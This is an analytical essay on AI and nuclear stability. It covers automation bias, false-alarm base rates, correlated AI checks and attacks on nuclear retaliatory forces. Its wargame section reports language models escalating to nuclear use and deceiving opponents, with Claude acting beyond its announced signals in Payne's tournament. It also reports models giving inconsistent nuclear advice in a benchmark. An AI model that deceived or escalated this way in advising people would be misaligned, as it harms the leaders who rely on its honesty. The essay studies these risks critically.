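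A simulated cockpit differs greatly from a command post, but soldiers have made similar errors in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. Horowitz attributes this to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. His other example, the Air France crash of 2009, is less convincing because the crew arguably trusted a machine too little. He writes that the pilots trusted an autopilot that indicated they were not crashing, but the autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew failed to act on repeated stall warnings.

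People can also be wrongly confident that a machine is working. In 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two of the US Navy's own jets while defending against Houthi drones and missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". One cause was a false belief that Link 16 and the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly. No AI was involved in these errors, and AI would not have helped if it had relied on the same broken network.

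*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the experiment closest to military judgment. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among the people who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability.

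The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the study cannot show how often trained officers would make the same mistake. But it does suggest that a short introduction to AI could make the mistake more likely, because a soldier who has just learned to use a chatbot may trust it more than one who has never used it.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz expects whole organizations to go through a similar change over time. At first, people overestimate a new technology's effectiveness, which encourages automation bias. Disappointment or accidents then create a trust gap, in which people trust the technology less than they should even as it improves. Eventually, experience brings their expectations in line with its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

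Trust gaps have affected weapons much older than AI. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. Almost a decade ago, a survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones, even when both had identical capabilities.

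Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might rely too heavily on an algorithm to warn of an attack, or take more risks in a crisis because it believes AI gives it superior surveillance. During a trust gap, officers might instead ignore a tool that could have shown them that a warning was false. Horowitz suggests that a little distrust could still be a useful hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks, even if the algorithm is good.

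The ship case looks like an error of the early period, and publicity about it could help create a trust gap. The senators warned that such failures could undermine confidence in American intelligence generally. They also cite a failure with a different cause, an American strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, according to public reports. If those reports are right, learning to watch for invented facts would not have protected an officer from this error, because the data had once been true.

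Horowitz calls the three-stage model notional. Calibration may be especially hard to reach in nuclear warning, because people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing when it is right and wrong, and a warning officer can serve for decades without seeing a real attack. The tools also change quickly, so an analyst who has learned the weaknesses of one chatbot may have to start again with its successor a few months later.

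### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov received his alarm at a very tense time. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov later told interviewers that he had been far from certain what to do. But he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the warning system was new and had flaws, and radar operators on the ground had seen nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

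Petrov knew that the warning came from a machine and knew something about that machine, whereas the report that American commanders read about the Chinese ship apparently looked like an analyst's own work. Petrov was also among the first people to judge the alarm. The first person to judge the chatbot's answer accepted it, and later readers could easily assume that someone had already checked it.

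A report of nuclear components on a ship in the Middle East would have been easier to believe during a war with Iran, consistent with Robert Jervis's argument that people fit new information to what they already believe. Petrov's alarm also matched the fears of the time, but he had reason to doubt it because its details did not match how he expected an attack to begin.

Governments should be careful about turning Petrov's decision into a rule, because his reasons made the alarm less likely to be true but did not prove it false. An enemy trying to kill the leadership before a larger attack might well begin with a few missiles, and ground radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to an AI system, or might not be on duty at all if the government trusted the system completely.

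### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Let q be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm sounds. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is really under way is

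0.99q / (0.99q + 0.0001(1 − q)).

If q is 1 in a million, then 100 million days would include about 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be right only about 1 percent of the time. If q is 1 in 1,000, the same number of days would include 100,000 attacks. The system would detect 99,000 of them and raise just under 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 91 percent of the time.

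The two cases differ only in how likely an attack was before the alarm. Nobody can measure that likelihood, so leaders have to judge it from their view of the rival. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is preparing for war will therefore draw the wrong conclusion from an alarm, even if it knows exactly how accurate the system is.

These results can be combined with the earlier model of reciprocal fear, in which a government prefers to strike once the chance of an enemy attack passes a threshold. One alarm would be enough to make a government with an 80 percent threshold prefer to strike if its leaders already put the daily chance of attack at about 1 in 2,500, or about 1 in 40,000 if the threshold were 20 percent. This simplifies by assuming that a launch after an alarm has the same consequences as any other first strike. In a calm year both governments would wait. As tension rose,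 the government with the lower threshold would become willing to launch on a single false alarm while it still thought an attack on any given day very unlikely.

Militaries turn to AI partly because they collect far more intelligence than analysts can read. Suppose software screens 10,000 cargo lists, one of which hides weapons components. If it flags that list but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent lists, analysts will get about ten false leads along with the real one. The software is useful because checking eleven leads is much easier than reading 10,000 lists, but an analyst who reports one of them as fact without checking will usually be wrong.

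### Why a second AI may not be a check

The obvious remedy is to check the alarm against a second sensor, which helps most if it works in a different way and its errors are unrelated to the first one's. In the quiet case above, an alarm from one system is right 1 percent of the time, but when two such independent systems sound an alarm on the same day, they are right about 99 percent of the time.

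A second AI that reads the same satellite data may add little evidence of an attack. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a missile plume in the data, both AIs may well classify it as one. Suppose the second AI repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 99 percent of its correct ones. Its agreement then raises the chance that the attack is real from 1 percent to only about 2 percent.

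| Chance of attack on a given day | One alarm is right | A second AI on the same data agrees | An independent sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 95% | more than 99.9% |

A second, independent sensor is just as useful when it does not confirm the first sensor's warning. In the tense case, if the second sensor should have detected an attack by now but has not, the chance of a real attack falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent.

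American officers had to make this kind of check on November 9, 1979, when screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. All the posts were displaying output from the same computer system, into which data from a test scenario had leaked, so their matching screens were not independent confirmation. Within minutes, officers directly contacted the satellite and radar crews, who had detected no missiles.

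Two language models from different companies can also share a mistake, because they may have learned from much of the same text. A model that reviews its own answer is likely to be even less independent. In the ship case, the second use of AI was not a check, since the analyst only asked for a formatted report. Returning to the underlying intelligence exposed the error. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar point in the *Global Times*, recommending the old intelligence discipline of checking information against multiple sources. But those sources need separate origins, because five reports that repeat one chatbot's answer contain no more evidence than the first.

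### Missing data and forged data

The accuracy figures in the example were invented, and no government could be sure of the real ones. Horowitz points out that a machine-learning system for detecting missile attacks would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. It would therefore learn what its designers expect an attack to look like. It might miss an attack that took some other form, or raise an alarm over a harmless event that nobody had thought to simulate.

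Testing cannot fully solve the problem of false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm in 10,000 days, its owner would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without seeing any. Engineers can test faster by replaying old sensor data, but they are limited to what has been archived. Most of that data comes from quiet times, whereas in a crisis a rival might be dispersing its missiles, jamming sensors and holding exercises. False alarms could therefore become more frequent in a crisis, when leaders would also be more likely to believe them.

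An adversary can also cause an error deliberately. Horowitz warns that rivals or third parties could hack an early-warning algorithm or spoof it with deceptive signals. A false alarm rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to this risk, because someone planning a deception can choose the moment when it will be most believable. A rival would usually have little reason to fake its own attack, since that might provoke a nuclear strike, but it might want to hide a real one or discredit the system with repeated false alarms. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have reason to fake an attack by one on the other.

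Fabricated media can mislead leaders even when no military system is compromised. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on social media, and American stock prices dipped briefly before local officials denied that there had been an explosion. A forged video of a president ordering an attack would probably not trigger a launch by itself, because officers would check their own sensors for signs of an attack. But it could make them quicker to interpret the next ambiguous signal as an attack, or persuade an angry public that the other side had struck first. Forgeries also make it easier to dismiss real evidence, including a message from a leader trying to calm a crisis.

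### How better detection could help

Under the right conditions, AI could reduce these dangers by lowering the rate of false alarms, for example by learning to recognize the kind of glare that caused the 1983 satellite false alarm. If a better system gave a false alarm on only 1 day in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, then in the quiet case about half of all alarms would be real, instead of 1 percent. An alarm would still be no reason to launch, but officers would have far fewer false ones to deal with.

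The extra minutes that leaders could gain from faster detection would help most if they gave an independent sensor time to report. For example, a president might have eight minutes to decide after a satellite alarm, while a ground radar needs ten to confirm or refute it. If AI shortened the analysis of the satellite data by three minutes, the president would have eleven minutes, enough time to get the radar result. The extra time would help much less if officers used it to run another program on the same satellite image.

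Both benefits depend on how governments use the improvement. A government could keep its watch officers and wait for radar confirmation, or it could cite the system's good record to justify cutting staff and planning for a faster launch. Waiting is easier for a government that is confident in its second-strike capability.

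## How people and language models behave in simulated crises

No leader is known to have faced a nuclear alarm with a language model available, so most evidence about what might happen comes from crisis simulations, or wargames. Players act as leaders or their advisers, read a briefing about an invented crisis, and choose a response. The organizers then tell them what happened next.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgment under uncertainty and pressure, and think the players' reasons matter as much as their choices. Researchers can use a game to learn which arguments persuade experts, or whether changing one fact in the briefing changes their decision. But the players know that nobody will die, so researchers can't use the results to estimate how often a real crisis would end in war. The players have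 also come to play a game, and League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that games give people an unrealistically strong bias toward action.

### A malfunction near Taiwan

From August 2023 to November 2024, the Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game about an AI-enabled weapon in a crisis over Taiwan, according to the archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the choices of 214 players in 48 teams. The players had government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds.

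Each team advised the American president as a US carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to protect the ships, and to avoid escalation. In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using the new weapon. Organizers varied what they told teams about its accuracy and the crew's training. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The team then had to deal with a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

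China's attitude affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The study had only 48 teams, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, experts who set rules for a weapon ought to care a good deal about how often it is wrong. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move nearly always did so again, and about 65 percent of those that began with de-escalatory actions acted aggressively after the misfire.

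The journalist Joshua Keating later played a version from the Chinese side, which he describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). In the game, a naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Keating's team agreed, on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel anyway, killing US soldiers. All the groups kept requiring a person's approval to fire, however dangerous the crisis became.

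This is modest evidence that people resist giving up formal control even when a machine could save them crucial seconds. But the malfunction was scripted, so the game could not test whether human approval would have prevented it.

### Language models in the experts' place

Lamparth and colleagues also gave the American version of the game to three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams of players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The results are mixed, although some later papers cite the study as showing that models are much more aggressive than experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing,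 GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

In the simulated discussions, the imaginary experts rarely disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices, so the models were a bad substitute for a group of people with different temperaments.

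The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that in a Taiwan game at George Mason University in December 2023, the human team was proactive and at times aggressive toward China, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive. One game is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that models are always more aggressive than people.

The best-known early evidence that language models are prone to escalate comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. Stanford HAI's brief on the same work, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military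 and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of this experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But if adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 can halve escalation, other words may well increase it,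 and the person writing the prompt may not know which effect their words will have.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In the most detailed test with newer models, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). One superpower had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

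Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. It chose from 30 verbal descriptions, each with a value that the model could not see. Complete surrender was worth −95, a return to the starting positions 0, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that chose the higher-value action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

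Every game included nuclear signaling by at least one side. Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The first figure may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every action scored at 450 or more, and two of those actions are threats against cities rather than nuclear use. The one game counted as having no tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

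| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic threats | Games with all-out war | Actions that matched signals | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

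Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest option they did choose was a return to the starting positions, which they used 45 times, or in about 7 percent of decisions. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

The game's rules partly explain this. A concession usually lost territory, and Payne describes no rule that counted deaths in the score. If only one side launched an all-out attack, it could win immediately, because the rules recognized mutual destruction only when both sides launched in the same turn. The game therefore largely left out second-strike capability, which is supposed to deter such an attack. But the scoring can't explain everything, because a symbolic gesture was worth only five points less than returning to the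 starting positions, and no model made one even when it was losing.

Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the surprise was how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception". Claude used deception most systematically. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. According to an appendix to the study, each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. If so, a false signal could shape a side's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied, which makes it weaker than a bluff in a real crisis.

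One of Payne's main examples of deception also has another plausible explanation. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of a game and then, on turn 19 of 20, chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne thinks it exploited its reputation for restraint. But its signal that turn announced the same campaign, and its written reasoning was that it was losing and had almost no time left, so desperation explains the move at least as well.

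Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the deadline games also had more frightening briefings, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated. One briefing told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In the earlier model of reciprocal fear, a player who believed this would strike, because an enemy attack would look nearly certain and a first strike much less damaging than waiting. In one game, Claude did not accept the briefing and noted that the intelligence had gaps. It opened by returning to the starting positions and eventually won.

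### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, tests models with single questions instead of long games. Two international relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program, and deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences that increased the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times.

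The scenarios have no correct answers. The researchers measure how often a model picks each option and whether it picks the same one when asked again. They give every scenario equal weight when calculating how often each option is picked. In the escalation scenarios, a model can recommend one of three options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

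The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 percent) and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9 percent). Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models almost unanimously advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

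When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did so for 42 percent. Models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences about national survival and a possible strategic strike had smaller effects than the choice of country, raising DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points and those of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4.

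These results look much milder than Payne's, partly because they measure single decisions rather than whole games. An average game in the tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half of all games would include at least one. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the models and the study design, since a benchmark question has no opponent who strikes back and no lead to lose.

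Fixed options can also make a model look more stubborn than it is. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often or answered more consistently.

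### Why the models escalate

Panda and Reddie suspect that the training texts explain the models' behavior. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, because deterrence depends on being believed. The models were presumably also trained on many thrillers, in which crises seldom end quietly because that would make a poor plot.

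League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think the design of the game may explain Payne's results. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and the players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. A few hundred inexpensive runs with a single model, changing one feature at a time, could probably identify it.

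Both explanations could be true, since a model with the goal of winning may draw on whatever the texts contain about how to win. Repeating a game would not distinguish between them. League and Dawson point out that running a biased model a thousand times only measures that model more precisely. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing history. A model that leads a thinly disguised Soviet Union may be doing something similar.

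### From games to real crises

Payne's 95 percent does not measure the risk of nuclear war. The models had nothing to lose, and Payne suggests they may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. More importantly, no government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep that decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate it. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Newer models released since these tests may also behave differently.

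The results matter more for models that advise military staff. Keating reports that the top American general in South Korea regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. Futurism, citing Politico, quotes an expert who has heard senior American commanders say they want help using wargame results in a crisis.

When a model is used as an adviser, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than average aggressiveness. A busy officer will probably ask a question once and get one confident answer with reasons, and an officer prone to automation bias would see no reason to ask again. In the benchmark, asking again sometimes changed the answer from a nuclear threat to no threat. Two officers in the same headquarters could therefore bring their commander opposite recommendations from the same model.

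A model could also distort a government's picture of its rival. If analysts asked a model what North Korea should do next and treated the answer as a forecast, they would see nuclear options about three times as often as if they had asked about the United States. Some of that difference may be accurate, because nuclear doctrines differ, and in a small sample a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But Jensen and colleagues can't tell how much. If the models exaggerate, leaders will overestimate the chance of an attack even if no sensor gives a false alarm.

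Militaries can reduce these problems with fairly little effort by asking each question several times, changing the order of the options, and testing models with the deadlines and frightening intelligence reports that a real crisis would bring. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it had them. Militaries should also ask the model explicitly for the best available concession. In Payne's games, concessions were listed as options and the models passed over them. On a real staff, the model may draw up the options itself, and a tired leader might not notice that a concession was missing.

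## Whether AI can endanger nuclear retaliation

AI could change what an attack would achieve, as well as causing mistakes about whether one is coming. In the model of reciprocal fear, a government that could destroy most of its rival's nuclear forces would lose less by striking first, so the rival would have reason to fear a strike even if every sensor worked perfectly.

Political scientists were debating whether new technology endangers nuclear retaliation before the current AI boom. Lieber and Press (2017) contend in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Lieber explains that more accurate weapons threaten missiles in hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens missiles that survive by hiding. Lieber and Press want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

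Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more skeptical in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they argued that AI will help the side searching for nuclear forces, but that the side hiding them has many cheap countermeasures. An attacker could use AI to find mobile missile launchers or submarines, disrupt the command system, or shoot down surviving missiles.

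### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, 10 survive. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that the fate of one launcher reveals nothing about the others, the chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 percent, one survives on average, and the chance that none does is 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

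The launchers' chances of survival are probably not independent, although assuming that they are simplifies the arithmetic. All the launchers may use the same type of decoy, receive the same order to scatter or shelter under the same bank of cloud, so the attacker's failures would tend to happen together. For example, an attack might have a 95 percent chance of going as planned, in which case it destroys each launcher with a probability of 99.9 percent. Otherwise, the defender has a trick that the attacker did not foresee, and that probability falls to 82 percent.

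| Assumption | Average chance of destroying a launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Independent outcomes | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| A 5% chance of an unforeseen trick | 99% | 1 | 86% |

The last two rows have the same average, but with a possible trick, the attacker is much more likely to destroy everything and also runs a 1 in 20 risk of facing about 18 surviving missiles. A leader deciding whether to attack would need to know whether that risk was really 1 in 20 or 1 in 3.

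Peacetime practice could not show whether an attack would succeed in war. An attacker could track individual launchers about 300 times without a failure, enough to be 95 percent confident of a success rate of at least 99 percent against launchers behaving as they do in peacetime. But it would learn nothing about tricks the enemy was saving for war. To be equally confident that such tricks would spoil fewer than 1 attack in 20, it would need 59 full-scale attacks with none spoiled, and it can make only one. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

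### Finding mobile launchers

A road-mobile launcher is a large truck that carries and fires a missile. The case that AI could help find these launchers is fairly strong, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Winter-Levy also points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an image classifier.

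Satellites are also passing overhead more often. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that two French satellites could photograph a given place once a day in the late 1980s, while 21 commercial SkySats can do so six times a day. The company that runs the SkySats plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day, or once every 48 minutes.

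Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the breakthrough to come from combining sources such as phones, drones, cyber intrusions and sensors in space. Bracken's model is the American car insurer whose phone app learns a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a teenager is driving. The comparison is suggestive, but the customer installs the app willingly, in return for a discount. A missile brigade would try to leave its phones behind. (It might not succeed. In 2018 a map published by the fitness app Strava revealed the jogging routes of soldiers at military bases.)

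An attacker who has found a mobile launcher still has to hit it, and Horowitz doubts that this is easy. The launcher may drive away while the information is reaching a weapon and the weapon is traveling. If it drives at 40 kilometers an hour and the process takes 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, an area of about 1,250 square kilometers. If one nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 4 kilometers, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area. A hundred launchers would require at least 2,500, far more than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed.

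The area the truck could be in shrinks with the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to 15 minutes would reduce the requirement from 25 warheads to about 6. AI could make the most difference here, by shortening the time between a photograph and an order to fire. Mountains and a sparse road network would also reduce the number of warheads needed. An attacker would not have to cover the whole area if it could watch the truck continuously and steer the weapon toward it in flight. Horowitz thinks relying on this would mean placing a lot of faith in uncertain technologies, especially against an enemy who is trying to hide.

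Ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud or in the dark, so continuous tracking from space would depend largely on radar. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald (2021) simulated radar satellites looking for moving launchers and found that a working system would need 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Launch prices have been falling, so the system may now cost less. MacDonald also found that countermeasures that are cheap or already available would defeat the system, whatever its price.

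Lalwani mentions some very simple countermeasures, including netting over roads, dummy launchers, and short drives at night or under thick cloud. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) criticizes earlier studies for assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly, and finds that simple changes in operating practice keep the missiles survivable today. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, Russia's forests also hide launchers, even from space.

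AI can also help a country hide its nuclear forces. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist expects AI to improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". A defender who knows roughly how an image classifier works can design a decoy to fool it, and the attacker uses up warheads on every convincing decoy.

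These replies assume that the launchers have left their garrisons. In peacetime many are probably at bases whose locations foreign governments have known for years, and a surprise attack on those bases would depend more on accurate missiles than on AI. The Soviet Union planned to scatter its launchers in a period of threat. Scattering protects them, but a rival could easily mistake it for preparation to fire.

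### Finding submarines

Submarines are the most important case, because a single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to make a first strike pointless. Seawater blocks nearly all radio and radar waves, so navies search mainly by listening, and the ocean is noisy. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

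Some people hope AI will make submarines easier to find by picking out faint traces in the combined data from sensors such as sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might detect a wake. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a Chinese plan for a five-layer network from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China is also developing underwater drones in sizes that no other country has attempted. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and a claim in Chinese articles that such a network could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Two RUSI analysts caution that this figure assumes many layers of linked sensors and a lot of data on what the target submarines sound like.

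*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) gives the most detailed reply. A sensor that searches a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine only once in a million times, it still gives a false alarm every hour. Better algorithms ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed targets but do not remove it, and published neural networks still perform worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

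Stefanick then works through a search that favors the hunter. Five Russian or Chinese submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers, in five separate areas that the United States already knows. Ten American attack submarines look for them at 10 kilometers an hour and always detect one within 10 kilometers. Nobody interferes with them. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can slip into water that the hunters have already covered, and the chance of having found a given one after t days is approximately

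1 − e^(−t/63).

After 60 days, the hunters have only about a 10 percent chance of having found all five submarines. After 180 days, the chance is 77 percent. If AI doubled the detection range, the 63 in the formula would fall to about 31, and the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to roughly 45 percent. The attacker would still be more likely than not to have missed at least one. It would also have to keep following each submarine after finding it.

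Drones might be able to follow submarines, but Horowitz notes that they would have to be quiet and long-lasting, which is difficult given their small size and limited power, and that communication underwater is hard. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to one another over 10 kilometers, which is generous because a signal that loud would probably alert the submarine. To always have a replacement close enough to take over, a navy would need a drone every 10 kilometers across 10 million square kilometers of ocean, or about 100,000 drones, plus many more in repair or in transit.

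*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, August 2026) reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, offered a real but incremental improvement in detection. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied, which makes submarines harder to detect there.

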